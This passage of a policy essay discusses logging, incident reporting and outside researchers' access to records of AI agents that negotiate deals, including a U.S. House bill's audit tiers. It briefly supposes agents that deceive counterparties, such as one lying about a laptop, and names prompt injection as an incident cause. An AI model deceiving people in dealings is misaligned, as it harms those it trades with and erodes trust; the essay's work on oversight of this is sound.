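More logging also means more surveillance. An agent that shops, answers email and books doctors' appointments would leave a record of much of its principal's life, and hackers, employers or the police might want that record. Keeping logs with each operator instead of in one central store would limit the damage from a leak. A logging rule could also cover only agents that make binding deals, and set a date for deleting the logs. But researchers would still need a right of access, which the EU AI Act's logging duties don't give them.

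Incident reporting mainly covers cases where something has gone wrong. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort the possible causes of incidents into the system, its context (such as a prompt injection) and the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. These records would be enough to explain many failed negotiations in detail.

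Incident reports can't show how common a failure is, because nobody reports the deals that went well. Forty reports of deceptive agents could come from a market with 400 negotiations or one with 40 million. Companies may also report less if they fear lawsuits, so a fall in reports might mean that agents have improved or that companies are disclosing less. A small random sample of ordinary negotiations would provide the missing comparison, and confidential reporting would reduce the fear of lawsuits. Reports would also help researchers learn what kinds of deception to look for in other logs.

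### The FRONTIER Act

Some bills would require AI developers to open their records to outside examiners. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, sets two levels of access based on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
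| Examiner | An independent auditor, every year | A licensed verification organisation as well, with reports at least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably requires | The same, on request and without redactions |
| Limits the developer may set | On-site review, and restrictions on notes and copies | Reasonable security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets |

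Under the bill, a verification organisation must state in its report any material limit on what it could see. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it must describe and justify the redaction, keep the redacted information for at least five years and send the full version to the Commerce Department. Breaking the access rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

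However, the bill gives access to the wrong records for research on cooperation. Its examiners assess catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This includes theft, even by false pretences, by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, but an agent that lies about a $390 laptop falls far below the threshold. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is similarly narrow. The bill also binds developers, but operators and marketplaces hold much of the record of a sale.

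The bill's access terms could still be a model for a law on agents' dealings that includes academics among the examiners. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on developers' catastrophic-risk audits, but according to the summary, it would preserve laws on how businesses deploy and use AI. A state could therefore require firms that run negotiating agents to show their logs to approved researchers. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no action beyond its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July.
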